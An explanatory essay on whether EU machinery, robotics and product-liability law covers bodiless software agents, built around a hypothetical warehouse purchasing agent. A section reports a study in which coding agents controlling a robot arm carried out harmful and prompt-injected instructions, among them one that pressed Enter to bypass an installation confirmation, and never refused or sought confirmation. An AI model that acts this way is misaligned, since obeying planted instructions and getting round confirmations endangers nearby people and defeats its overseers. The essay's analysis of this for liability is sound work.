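# Safety and liability rules that assume a physical machine, and how they apply to software agents

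## What do machine safety rules take for granted?

Machine safety rules are the laws and technical standards for building equipment that does not injure the people who work near it. In Europe, the main law is the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), which replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. Designers worldwide also use ISO 12100, the basic standard in the field, which the International Organization for Standardization published as *Safety of machinery* (2010). These rules cover equipment such as presses, circular saws, chainsaws, vehicle lifts and industrial robots.

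Companies now also use AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out a series of actions towards a goal with little human approval. Many are software agents, which have no body and act only through other software, payments and messages to people. They can lose their owners a lot of money, or lead someone into danger, without touching anything. Whether existing safety and liability rules cover them depends largely on what the people who wrote the rules assumed about how harm happens.

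### From hazard to injury

In a warehouse, a motor-driven robot arm lifts boxes from a conveyor onto pallets. A worker walks within its reach, and the arm strikes her and breaks her wrist. The accident requires a source of energy or movement, a person within its reach, contact between the two, and an injury. Machine safety engineers try to interrupt that sequence at some point before the injury.

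ISO defines fixed terms for the sequence. Harm means "physical injury or damage to health". A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous situation is one in which a person is exposed to at least one hazard. The moving arm is therefore a hazard even when the warehouse is empty. A hazardous situation begins when the worker steps within reach, and the blow is a hazardous event. Designers must assume that any hazard on a machine will eventually cause harm if nobody addresses it.

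Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, used this chain to screen spoken or written commands to robots, and put its middle link into a formula:

hs(η, p, s) ≜ Exposed(p, η, s)

When the world is in state s, person p is in a hazardous situation with respect to hazard η exactly when p is exposed to η. On this account, exposure means that conditions of space, time and cause put the person within the hazard's sphere of influence. A designer can remove η or keep the machine out of every state in which p is exposed to it.

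The Machinery Regulation has its own version of these terms in Part A of Annex III, the annex that contains its safety requirements.

| Term | Meaning in Annex III, Part A | In the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | "a potential source of injury or damage to health" | The moving arm and the box in its gripper |
| Danger zone | Any zone in or around the machine where a person's health or safety is at risk | The floor within reach of the arm |
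| Exposed person | "any person wholly or partially in a danger zone" | A worker who steps or leans into that area |
| Risk | The probability of an injury or damage to health in a hazardous situation, combined with its degree | How likely a blow is, and how bad it would be |
| Guard | A part of the machine that protects "by means of a physical barrier" | The fence around the arm |

These definitions are narrower than the formula. Obi and colleagues allow for causal conditions, which might in principle operate at a distance, but under the EU text a person counts as exposed only if they are in a particular place.

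The hazards go beyond physical contact. ISO's examples include noise, high temperature and unhealthy posture, and the regulation also obliges manufacturers to reduce psychological stress on operators. In all of these cases, a machine can harm the body or mind of someone near it. It is less clear whether the rules protect property. Article 1 of the regulation lists the protection of property among its aims, "where appropriate", but the regulation's definition of hazard doesn't include it, and ISO 12100 doesn't cover damage to property, domestic animals or the environment.

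The regulation treats software as a possible cause of machine accidents. Manufacturers must protect safety-critical software against corruption and assess hazards that could arise as a machine's "self-evolving behaviour" develops. The revision of ISO 12100 takes the same approach, according to *EN ISO 12100 is being revised*, an article from IBF Solutions, which sells compliance software. Two drafts failed in voting, and a third went out for comment in August 2026. The third draft adds AI and cyber breaches as possible triggers of hazardous events but leaves the list of hazards almost unchanged, though a new note allows designers to use the same assessment process for damage to property, animals or the environment. So if a hacker takes over a robot arm, the intrusion matters because the arm may then hit someone, but the list has no entry for an intrusion that empties the company's bank account.

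Even the word "failure" fits software badly. ISO defines it as the point at which an item stops being able to perform a required function, and adds that the concept does not apply to items consisting only of software. This is presumably because programs don't wear out as bearings do, and most of their errors are present from the first day. ISO uses "fault" for a state of being unable to perform, which can exist without an earlier failure. Neither word clearly covers an AI agent that places a foolish order, since every component may be working as built.

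### Design, protect, warn

Before selling a machine, the manufacturer has to carry out a risk assessment. Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation this means fixing the limits of the machine (including misuse that one can reasonably foresee), identifying its hazards, estimating how severe and how probable an injury would be, and deciding whether the risk needs to come down. If it does, the manufacturer must apply measures in a set order:

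1. Eliminate the hazard through the design or, if that is impossible, minimise the risk.
2. Take protective measures against the risks that remain.
3. Inform users of whatever risk is left, including any need for training or protective equipment.

For the robot arm, the designer might first choose a lighter arm and a lower speed, so that a blow causes bruises rather than broken bones. A fence comes next, with a gate that stops the arm when someone opens it. Signs and training come last. The measures that depend least on people's behavior come first, because a slower arm reduces harm whatever people do, while a sign helps only those who read and obey it. ISO also prefers measures that designers build in over measures that users add, and notes that built-in measures are usually more effective.

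This order can also apply to software agents. A company could "design out" the risk of a bad payment by never giving an agent access to the bank account. The physical assumption comes one step earlier, in the definition of the hazards to which the order applies. Most of the requirements in Annex III bind the manufacturer only where the corresponding hazard exists. If a product could cause only financial loss, the assessment would find no such hazards, and the manufacturer would have to meet few requirements beyond those on general safety principles, markings and instructions.

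### How EU product law works

The Machinery Regulation shares a common structure with a family of EU laws. Ashton (2026), in *European product act*, a briefing for members of the European Parliament, traces that structure to the New Legislative Framework of 2008, a set of model provisions for laws on individual types of product. Legislators write essential requirements, which set a result, such as that moving parts must not cause accidents through contact, and leave the engineering open. European standards bodies then supply the technical detail in harmonised standards. If a manufacturer follows such a standard, its product is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements. A manufacturer that uses its own solution has to show that the solution meets them. The process of showing that a product meets the requirements is called conformity assessment. Manufacturers do this themselves for many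 products, and an independent body takes part for others. The manufacturer then puts the CE mark on the product and may sell it throughout the EU, where national market surveillance authorities can check it later.

Much therefore depends on the standards, which are slow to arrive. The Commission wanted standards for the new Machinery Regulation by 20 January 2026. The revised ISO 12100 missed that date, and IBF Solutions expects the 2010 edition will have to be used for now. In October 2026 the Commission proposed changes meant to cut the average time for writing a European standard from six years to four (*EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, The Brussels Times, 2026). Where no standard is ready, some product laws let the Commission write "common specifications" instead.

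The framework also concentrates on the moment when a product first reaches the market. Ashton notes this in connection with repair and recycling, but it matters at least as much for software. A robot arm's reach is set at the factory and seldom changes much afterwards, while what a software agent can access changes whenever someone gives it another password.

### The purchasing agent

A software agent usually consists of a language model inside a loop of ordinary code. The model receives a goal and a list of tools, then produces a request, such as an order for forty rolls of stretch film. The surrounding code sends the request to the supplier's API, an interface through which one program gives instructions to another. It also sends a credential, which is a password, key or token that lets the agent use the account. The supplier's system checks the credential, books the order and returns a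 confirmation, which the model reads before choosing its next step. The check establishes that the request comes from an authorised account, but quite possibly nobody checks whether forty rolls is a sensible quantity.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) regards this use of outside tools as the critical difference between an agent and a language model on its own. The designer of the robot arm could start with a floor plan, but the paper advises the company that supplies an agent to start its legal work with a full list of what the agent can do, which systems it connects to, where its data goes and whom its actions affect.

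The warehouse with the robot arm could also use such an agent for purchasing. The agent would order packaging and spare parts from suppliers through an API, pay from a company account and send instructions to staff. Nannini and colleagues describe similar finance agents, which extract data from invoices, compare it with purchase orders and trigger payments through banking APIs. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) recounts how the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine in 2025. The agent repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost, and the business had lost money by the end of the month. A later version at the offices of the Wall Street Journal lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. By ordering the fish, an agent with no body set in motion a physical delivery that other people carried out.

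Suppose the purchasing agent makes three mistakes in one week. It confuses cartons with single rolls and buys many times more film than needed. It pays a forged invoice. Then, with the shelves full, it messages the night shift to stack the surplus in the aisle beside the robot arm. The arm's fence is open for repairs, and the arm hits one of the workers.

The injury fits the machine safety model well: the arm is the hazard, the aisle is the danger zone and the worker is the exposed person. But this description does not include the agent, whose message put him there. The model does not apply to the film or the forged invoice. Nobody was in a danger zone, and the company suffered what lawyers call pure economic loss, a loss of money that does not result from injury to a person or damage to property.

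Rules written for AI can have gaps of their own. Gardhouse and colleagues criticise regulation that treats AI systems as static artifacts whose effects always pass through a human user. That description fits the message to the night shift, which had no effect until people acted on it, but not the payment, which went from program to program.

### How a rule can miss the agent

A safety rule's definitions may exclude software agents. The EU machinery regulation defines machinery as having linked parts, at least one of which moves. A robot arm meets this definition, but a software agent that makes purchases does not, so its maker has no duties under the regulation, however large the losses the agent causes. That would change only if the regulation's scope were changed or a different law applied.

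A rule may also cover software but not count financial loss as harm. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amends the EU's AI Act, narrows the term "safety component" to AI systems whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. A second program that watched the purchasing agent and blocked suspicious payments would not qualify, because it would protect only a bank balance. Covering more kinds of software would not help; legislators would have to change what counts as harm. Ashton reports that Orgalim, an association of European technology industries, wants a similar change to the EU's market surveillance rules, so that they treat economic harm from non-compliant products as a risk. Orgalim is concerned about unfair competition, not agents, but if legislators can broaden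 the definition for that reason, they could also broaden it to cover losses caused by agents.

Finally, a rule may cover both the agent and the loss but require a safeguard that has nothing to act on. A software agent has no physical workspace to fence off and no motors to disconnect from power. A stop button could halt the purchasing agent's program, but it would not recover money that had already left the account. In such a case, the drafters would have to identify the safeguard's purpose and find another way to achieve it.

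These defects occur together in the Machinery Regulation. Merely adding "software" to its definition of machinery would achieve little, because the purchasing agent would count as a machine with no hazards and most of the safety requirements would still not apply to it.

Some omissions, however, are deliberate because another law covers the subject. Until the EU changed the rules in 2026, the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply directly to machinery containing AI. According to an official memorandum on the Northern Ireland Assembly's website, those requirements will now apply through the Machinery Regulation, once the Commission has adopted further legal acts adding them to its Annex III. Eurogip, a French occupational-risk organisation, quotes the stated reason for the change, which is to simplify the rules for AI-enabled machinery by moving to "a sectoral approach".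 The legislature therefore chose to leave machinery off the AI Act's main list, though someone reading only that Act could mistake the omission for a gap.

The Machinery Regulation excludes information technology equipment insofar as EU directives on low-voltage and radio equipment cover it. Those directives deal with matters such as electric shock and radio interference. They protect a technician who touches the server on which the purchasing agent runs, but they don't regulate what the agent buys. Contract law and payment law are more likely to apply to its orders and payments.

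## Which legal definitions of machine and robot require a body?

The European Union's *Directive 2006/42/EC* (2006), which the Machinery Regulation replaces, defines a machine as an assembly with a drive system, "consisting of linked parts or components, at least one of ...", for a specific application. The Regulation keeps those words. Both laws also cover several variants, including hand-operated hoists, which need no drive system, and machines that still need connecting to a power supply. Every variant has at least one moving part, which a software agent lacks.

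In 2023 the legislators added a variant that covers an assembly "missing only the uploading of the software intended for the specific application". A robot arm delivered without its program is therefore a machine. The program alone isn't a machine, but it may be a safety component, which the law regulates alongside machines. The Directive's definition of a safety component doesn't mention software, but the European Union's new Regulation extends it to "a physical or digital component, including software, of a product within the scope". The component must perform a safety function, be placed on the market separately and endanger people if it fails, and the machine must be able to run without it or with an ordinary part in its place. A vision program that halts the arm when a worker comes near could qualify. The purchasing agent could not, because it isn't a component of any machine.

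Like the Regulation, the Directive excludes information technology equipment, along with household appliances, ordinary office machinery and electric motors, all objects that might otherwise count as machines. A software agent falls outside the definition anyway, so repealing the exclusion might extend the laws to servers with spinning fans, but not to the programs that run on them.

### What counts as a robot

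The Regulation never uses the word "robot", so the usual definition comes from ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (ISO 8373, 2021). It defines a robot as a "programmed actuated mechanism" with a degree of autonomy, which performs "locomotion, manipulation or positioning". An actuator converts energy into motion. Autonomy is the ability to perform intended tasks "based on current state and sensing, without human intervention". The purchasing agent arguably has autonomy, since it reads stock levels and orders what is missing, but it has no actuated mechanism. ISO lists reasoning and planning algorithms as examples of "robotic technology", meaning knowledge that engineers use to design robots. It also counts "providing guidance or information" among the tasks of service robots. A machine on wheels that directs drivers to the loading bay can therefore be a robot, but a chatbot that gives the same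 directions cannot, because it has no actuators.

The next edition is unlikely to change this. ISO's December 2025 draft repeats the definition word for word and adds a note that sorts robots by their "basic mechanical structure" into manipulators, mobile platforms and wearable robots.

*Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* (Mahler, 2024) compares ISO's definition of a robot with the EU's definition of machinery. Both require some form of drive, but only a robot has to be programmed and partly autonomous. Machinery therefore includes most robots and many machines that are not robots. A software agent is programmed and partly autonomous, but it has no drive, so it meets neither definition.

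ISO's safety standards also assume a physical machine. *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025), or ISO 10218-1, covers industrial robots. *ISO 10218-1:2025*, an article from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), describes these as manipulators that can move along three or more axes. The standard treats a robot as partly completed machinery, because an arm has no definite use until someone fits a tool and installs it. It also creates a class of robots with lighter requirements and a test for the maximum force they can exert. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* explains that this class is for very weak robots that pose no significant hazard. A software agent exerts no physical force, so the test would not capture the harm it did by emptying a bank account.

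The current standard for service robots is ISO 13482, published in 2014. Its replacement, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, has reached the final draft stage and bases its requirements on "the conditions for physical human-robot contact". A 2024 ISO draft has a clause on "autonomous decisions and actions", but the clauses around it cover batteries, collisions, the robot's shape and the surfaces it travels over.

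Political bodies also define robots largely as physical machines. In 2017 the European Parliament adopted a resolution calling for wide-ranging laws on robotics, including rules on liability. Its list of the characteristics of a "smart robot" made learning from experience optional but required "at least minimal physical support", in Mahler's paraphrase. South Korea's law promoting intelligent robots covers mechanical devices that perceive their surroundings, assess the situation and act autonomously, together with the software needed to run them. The Japanese, Indian and French industrial standards are identical to ISO's 2021 vocabulary. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body that publishes statistics on robot sales, excludes software bots from its definition.

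| Definition | Operative words or content | Physical element |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery, in the European Union's Directive and Regulation | "linked parts or components, at least one of which moves" | A moving part |
| Safety component, in the European Union's Regulation | "a physical or digital component, including software" | The machine to which it belongs |
| Robot, in ISO 8373:2021 | "programmed actuated mechanism" | A powered mechanism |
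| Industrial robot, in ISO 8373:2021 | "reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator" | Jointed or sliding segments |
| Scope of ISO 10218-1:2025 | Treats the robot "as an incomplete machine" | An arm without its final tool |
| Scope of ISO 13482, final draft | "physical human-robot contact" | A body that can touch people |
| Smart robot, European Parliament, 2017 | "at least minimal physical support", in Mahler's paraphrase | Some physical support |
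| Robot, International Federation of Robotics | Excludes software bots | A physical robot |
| Intelligent robot, South Korea | A mechanical device, with its software | The device |
| Robot, Japan | Identical to ISO 8373:2021 | A powered mechanism |

The Parliament's wording is the loosest of these. Its "minimal physical support" could be read to include the server that runs the purchasing agent, but then every program would be a robot.

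### What "self-evolving behaviour" adds

The Regulation does contain new rules for machines that learn. It uses the term "self-evolving behaviour" rather than AI, and doesn't define it. Intertek (2025), a testing company, reports considerable debate about the phrase and argues that it covers much more than many technologists would assume. It is unclear, for example, whether it covers models that developers train once and then freeze, which are products of machine learning but don't go on learning in use. The Regulation's preamble exempts software "incapable of learning or evolving, and programmed only to execute certain automated functions" from outside assessment. A frozen vision model may count as incapable of learning, but hardly as programmed only to execute certain functions.

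If a machine-learning system with self-evolving behaviour performs a safety function, the manufacturer must involve an independent body in its conformity assessment, as for vehicle lifts and cartridge-operated fixing tools. The European Union's legislators argue that such systems' opacity, autonomy, connectivity and dependence on data might make harm more likely and more severe. The control system must keep the machine within its "defined task and movement space", and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. Safety software must record data on its decisions, and the data must be kept for a year. Where relevant, the machine must also inform its operators of what it is about to do and why.

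The purchasing agent's owner would benefit from several of these duties, which would provide a record of the agent's decisions, a way to correct it and a guarantee that it keeps to its task. But the Regulation attaches each duty to a machine or to a component that protects people from one. The strict assessment category, for example, covers safety components and "machinery that has embedded systems" of this type. A program that learns to negotiate with suppliers is neither, however much its behaviour evolves. The additions change how thoroughly a manufacturer must check a machine, but not the definition of a machine. The same limit applies to the AI Act requirements that are due to reach machinery through this Regulation.

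Mahler points out that the manufacturer has to define a robot's task and movement space, but in practice users often decide what the robot does and where, and they change their minds. He expects future standards to resolve this. The problem is greater when the user hands those decisions to a software agent.

### An agent that commands a robot

If the warehouse gives its purchasing agent access to the robot arm so that it can unpack late deliveries overnight, the agent could break someone's wrist even though it has no body of its own. The agent runs on a server in another city and sends commands through the arm's API.

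If the arm's manufacturer had supplied the agent as part of the control system, the manufacturer would have to assess the agent along with the motors and joints. ISO counts the control system as part of the robot, and the Regulation requires manufacturers to design control systems so that errors in their logic do not lead to hazardous situations.

Here, however, the warehouse connected the agent later, so Section 1.1.9 of Annex III applies. The arm's manufacturer must design it so that connecting another device to it, directly or through "any remote device that communicates with" it, does not lead to a hazardous situation. An agent is not obviously a device, but the server it runs on is. The arm must also collect evidence of any intervention in its software or configuration, and its control system must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties. Under the Regulation,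 the manufacturer's measures against such attempts need only be proportionate and limited to the safety of the product. All of these duties fall on the manufacturer, and the company that supplied the agent has none under the Regulation.

The warehouse itself might have to carry out a new conformity assessment, which is required of anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to a machine, by physical or digital means. Connecting an agent could be such a modification if the manufacturer had not foreseen it and it created a new hazard or increased an existing risk. But under the European Union's definition, the change must also require new guards or protective devices that involve altering the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong. If the existing fence still protects everyone, the warehouse has not made a substantial modification, even though a language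 model now decides what the arm picks up.

Section 1.1.9 works well where the arm's maker can build in limits that no outside program can override, such as a maximum speed, but less well where the danger depends on what the arm is handling. Sun and Zhang studied this problem in *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (November 2026) by testing coding agents, which are AI agents that write and run their own programs, on 36 tasks with a simulated robot arm. In some tasks, the user made an innocent request that the surroundings made dangerous, such as switching on an induction cooker with an empty pot on it. In others, the user asked for something harmful. In the rest, an attacker used indirect prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that the agent had to read, such as an email or a forged software update.

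Three OpenAI models controlled the arm through Codex, the company's coding agent. One of the models ran at three levels of reasoning effort. Human annotators watched recordings of the runs and judged whether each had reached an unsafe state. They counted an attack on the robot's settings as successful once the agent had saved the change. The table gives the percentage of runs with an unsafe outcome, rounded to the nearest whole number.

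| Model | Innocent request | Malicious user | Hidden instructions | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra, low effort | 71 | 50 | 91 | 72 |
| GPT-6-Astra, medium effort | 76 | 63 | 82 | 75 |
| GPT-6-Astra, high effort | 94 | 100 | 91 | 94 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 100 | 86 | 82 | 91 |
| GPT-6.1-Terra | 82 | 71 | 82 | 80 |

No model refused a task or asked for confirmation in any recorded run. In the runs that ended safely, the agent tried to follow its instructions but failed. GPT-6-Astra did worse with more reasoning effort, probably because it became better at completing tasks, including harmful ones.

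The samples are small. The unrounded percentages imply that three of the five rows cover 35 tasks rather than 36, and that the column for malicious users covers only seven or eight. Every task contained a danger, so the rates don't show how often an agent would cause harm in ordinary work. Sun and Zhang also ran five tasks once each on a real robot arm, and all five ended badly. The agent rubbed a wet tissue over a bare memory module, spilled water on another and drew three offensive pictures on a whiteboard, including a Nazi flag. They present these runs as evidence that the risk is real, not as an estimate of how often it occurs.

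Few of these outcomes involve the injury or damage to health that the Machinery Regulation is concerned with. A wet memory module is damaged property, and a Nazi flag on a whiteboard injures nobody physically. In one simulated attack, an email led the agent to cut the permitted rotation of a joint from 320 degrees to 40, which made the arm less useful and, if anything, less dangerous. In another, an email led the agent to press Enter on a keyboard while a window offering to install malicious software was open. The key press bypassed the confirmation that agent software normally requires before such an installation, and the harm was to a computer. Machinery law applies only to systems with a body, but it doesn't address every harm those systems cause.

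The cooker is different, since an overheated pot can start a fire. But the maker of the arm could hardly prevent this, because pressing a switch is normally harmless and the arm's controller has no information about what is on the hob. Industrial practice divides the work of dealing with such dangers. The first part of ISO 10218 covers the robot alone, and the second covers the integrator, who installs it for a particular application such as welding and assesses the hazards that application adds. But a general-purpose agent can give the arm a new application with every instruction, so in effect it does the integrator's job many times a day without the risk assessment.

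### Should the law define robots by their bodies?

Some legal scholars think the definition should include a body. In *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (2015), Ryan Calo names three qualities that set robots apart from earlier computer technology. They are embodied, so software can now do physical harm. Their behaviour is emergent, meaning they solve problems in ways nobody anticipated. And people tend to respond to them as if they were social beings. Embodiment matters to the law because courts have been fairly tolerant of faulty software while the harm was mostly lost data or money, but they are likely to be stricter when it injures people.

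This explains machinery law well, because injuries can be irreversible and a fence or a speed limit prevents them whatever the software does. But the purchasing agent also has two of Calo's three qualities. It may find an unexpected way to meet its targets, and the night shift may follow its messages as if they came from a manager. Calo's argument supports special rules for things that can hit people, but it doesn't show that other systems need no rules.

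In *You Might Be a Robot* (2020), Bryan Casey and Mark Lemley argue that there may be no right definition of a robot, because the technology changes quickly and the boundaries between robots, people and simple machines keep blurring. They criticise a Californian law on social media bots for defining "bot" too broadly, and American vehicle standards for assuming that every driver is human. They advise regulating behaviour rather than things. Where the law must distinguish robots from other entities, they would rather courts decide case by case than legislators fix a definition in advance.

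Applied to the warehouse, their approach would place a duty on anyone whose system directs powered movement near people, including the agent's supplier. Nobody would need to decide whether the agent is a machine. It is harder to see how the approach could replace the whole Machinery Regulation, because manufacturers have to know before they sell a product whether it needs a risk assessment and a CE mark, and they can't wait for a court to decide. Casey and Lemley accept that some definitions are unavoidable, but they want these to be temporary and would leave them to regulators. The Regulation gives regulators a little of this flexibility. The Commission can add, remove or move categories of machinery and related products in the list of those that need stricter assessment, but it can't change the definition of machinery. Its first general review, due by July 2028, must cover the safety requirements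 and the assessment procedures, but doesn't have to cover the definitions.

A defender of the current law could reply that nobody wrote it for software, so its failure to cover agents is not a flaw. The preamble offers some support. The European Union's legislators describe the problem as the large number of accidents that machinery directly causes, and they exclude several products to avoid regulating them twice. Mahler similarly sees the Regulation as a "basic" law that secures a minimum of physical safety and leaves wider concerns, such as fundamental rights, to the AI Act. The reply is convincing for the forged invoice, because machinery inspectors have no particular skill in checking payments, and a gap would exist only if payment law and contract law also failed to cover it.

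The reply is much weaker for the agent that controls the arm. The same preamble states that the Regulation should cover "the safety risks stemming from new digital technologies", and an agent that could swing a robot arm into a worker plainly poses such a risk. The legislators placed the duty to prevent this on the arm's manufacturer, who may never have heard of the agent. The agent's supplier can test how it behaves with a robot and train it to stop when the camera shows a person in the way. Machinery law exists to prevent this kind of injury, but it does not require the supplier to take these steps, though other laws may.

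## Does product law cover software sold without a device?

If an agent breaks a worker's wrist with a robot arm, the agent's supplier has breached no duty under machinery law but may still have to pay for the injury. Product liability law decides who compensates people harmed by a product, while general product safety law requires companies to sell only safe products. Both apply to products with or without moving parts, but lawyers have long disagreed about whether software sold without a device counts as a "product".

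### Why it mattered whether software came on a disc

The EU's first product liability law, Directive 85/374/EEC of 1985, made producers pay for damage from defective products even if they had not been careless. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2024), a product originally had to be a movable physical object. The directive expressly added electricity, which suggested that it excluded other intangible things. Software therefore counted only if it had some physical form, such as a CD, so a program that was a product on a disc could fall outside the directive when downloaded.

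US courts distinguished products from services. *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024) traces the distinction to the rise of strict liability, or liability without proof of carelessness. By the mid-twentieth century, courts were applying it to mass-produced goods, such as a Coca-Cola bottle that explodes because of a hairline crack. The manufacturer could test its bottles and spread the cost of accidents over all its customers, while an injured customer could hardly prove what had gone wrong in the factory. Courts did not want to hold doctors, architects or accountants to the same standard, because these professionals sell their judgement. One Californian court reasoned that a product is a physical article whose flaws are "ultimately objectively measurable", whereas a service is human action, and a court can only ask whether it was reasonable in the circumstances.

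Tangibility was a rough way to separate things that an expert can inspect from work that a court has to judge. Software has features of both. A developer can copy a software purchasing agent as cheaply as a factory mass-produces goods, but the agent's choice of supplier looks more like the work of a human buyer.

The European Commission's *Report on the safety and liability implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) identified the same difficulty in EU law. Software that steers a physical product could count as part of that product, but some stand-alone software was "more difficult to classify". EU safety laws for individual types of product generally had no specific provisions for stand-alone software, though the law on medical devices did. The Commission suggested that such software, including downloaded apps, could need explicit requirements. It also thought that product safety already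 covered more than mechanical and electrical dangers. For example, Iceland had reported a children's smartwatch that would not hurt the child directly, but whose weak security could let a stranger track and contact the child.

### Software in the new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces the 1985 directive, counts software as a product for liability purposes. According to its preamble, this applies whether the software is stored on a device, runs in the cloud or is supplied as a subscription service. A purchasing agent that runs on its supplier's server is therefore a product, even though the warehouse using it never receives a copy.

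The directive still does not cover services "as such" or information. The exclusion of information matters for agents that cause harm through what they tell people. The directive also exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company builds such software into an agent and sells the agent, the company is liable for defects in the software, not the volunteers who wrote it.

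The distinction between software and services could still cause problems. Suppose the warehouse hires a purchasing firm that does the work with an agent it developed itself. The warehouse has bought a service, but the agent may still be a product, with the purchasing firm as its manufacturer, because the directive's definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who develops a product for their own use. Someone injured by the agent would have to show that the defect was in the agent, not in how the firm's staff used it.

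The new directive covers products that companies first place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 changed the date from 9 December. Products already on the market by then stay under the 1985 directive, and it is unclear whether that directive covers software.

Injured people will normally rely on the national laws that implement the directive, and some of these are late. Less than four months before the deadline, the law firm Reed Smith's survey *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished. Twelve other states had drafts and seven had taken first steps. The firm knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that Germany's parliament passed its law in October. Austria still had no government bill in parliament on 4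 December, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026).

### Who is the manufacturer of an agent?

One company usually trains the language model and another builds the agent around it. A third may sell the agent under its own brand, and the customer connects it to accounts and machines. The directive can make more than one of them liable for the same injury, and the injured person can then claim the full amount from any of those liable.

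| Party | When it is liable under the directive | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | It develops a defective product | The company that built the purchasing agent |
| Brand owner | It puts its name or trademark on the product | A logistics firm that sells the agent as its own |
| Business that builds for itself | It develops a product for its own use | A warehouse that assembles an agent from a model and open-source code |
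| Component maker | Its defective component makes the whole product defective | The company that trained the language model |
| Modifier | It substantially modifies the product outside the manufacturer's control, then supplies it or puts it into service | A consultancy that adapts the agent to run machinery |
| Importer or authorised representative | The manufacturer is outside the EU | A European reseller of an American agent |
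| Distributor, and in some cases an online marketplace | It cannot name a liable company in the EU, or its own supplier, within a month | An online shop for agents |

ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) highlights brand owners, who are liable without fault when their agents harm people, but not when the agents lose people's money. It reports that JPMorgan makes customers bear the losses from its AI agent. A supplier could not shift liability for injuries in the same way, because the directive prohibits contract terms that limit its liability to the injured person.

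One rule in the directive still assumes physical delivery. If a foreign manufacturer has neither an importer nor a representative in the EU, the injured person can claim compensation from the "fulfilment service provider", defined as a business that provides at least two of warehousing, packaging, addressing and dispatching. An agent that customers reach over the internet needs none of these services. If its developer sells it directly from a website outside the EU, the injured person may have nobody in the EU to sue under the directive.

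Liability for connected products depends on what the directive calls the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer is liable for components that it integrates or whose integration it authorises. But according to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer does not consent to a connection merely by making it technically possible, recommending certain brands or failing to prohibit it. The maker of a robot arm with an open API is therefore not liable for every defective agent that a customer connects to it, and the agent's developer is not liable for every tool that a customer adds.

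This leaves accidents that result from combining the arm and the agent. A court judging the arm has to consider how other products that can be expected to be used with it could foreseeably affect it. If customers commonly connect agents to such arms, an arm that lets any program override its speed limit may itself be defective. A court judging the agent has to consider its reasonably foreseeable use, which would include running robots if the developer advertises it for that. The warehouse that connected the two counts as a manufacturer only if it substantially modified one of them, but the directive leaves national negligence rules in place, and those may apply to the warehouse.

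An attacker's involvement does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim. Suppose an attacker hides instructions in an email, and an agent follows them and swings a robot arm into a worker. If the agent was defective because it obeyed such instructions too easily, its manufacturer still owes the worker full compensation. A court may award less only if the worker, or someone for whom the worker is responsible, was also at fault.

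### When is an agent defective?

Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that "a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. The expectations are those of the public at large, and they concern safety rather than fitness for use. An agent that buys far too much packaging film may be a poor purchasing tool without being defective. An agent that drives a robot arm into someone is a much clearer case of a defect.

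Courts must also consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after it is sold. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able "to develop unexpected behaviour" remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. A developer therefore cannot avoid liability just by showing that nobody foresaw what its agent did. But it has a defence if scientific and technical knowledge was too limited for anyone to discover the defect while the developer controlled the product. This defence probably won't help agent developers much, because they know their products sometimes act unpredictably, even if they cannot predict the particular mistake. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude the defence, while Germany keeps it for most products.

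Warnings do not make an otherwise defective product safe. The preamble also counts some misuse as foreseeable, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration. A court could well apply the same reasoning to a user who approves an agent's requests without reading them, which is equally predictable.

The directive deals more with what happens after a sale than machinery law does. A manufacturer normally escapes liability if the defect probably arose after the product reached the market. It cannot use that defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within its control, and its control lasts for as long as it can supply updates. A developer that runs an agent on its own servers can change the agent at any time, so it will rarely be able to use this defence.

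The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, which is difficult when the decision came from a large neural network. The directive helps in several ways:

- A claimant with a plausible case can have the court order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant fails to do so, the court presumes that the product is defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product malfunctioned obviously in ordinary use, or if it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage.
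- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect or causal link is likely, and the court then presumes it.

The manufacturer can rebut each of these presumptions. The most useful evidence for the worker with the broken wrist would be a log of what the agent read and which commands it sent. But the duty to disclose covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal, so a developer that kept no logs may have nothing to hand over. Unlike the Machinery Regulation, the directive does not require decisions to be recorded.

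The preamble also allows a court to find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. This could help people harmed by an agent, since every customer on a given version runs the same code. The developer would reply that the agents had different instructions, tools and stored data, and that the defect lay in those rather than in the code.

It is unclear how much safety the public can expect from an agent. Nicolas expects that courts will have to work out when software errors justify compensation. The coding agents that Sun and Zhang tested never refused a dangerous task. Even if other agents on the market behave the same way, a developer's argument that nobody can expect better would look weak, because the legal test concerns the safety people are entitled to, and an entire industry can fall short of that.

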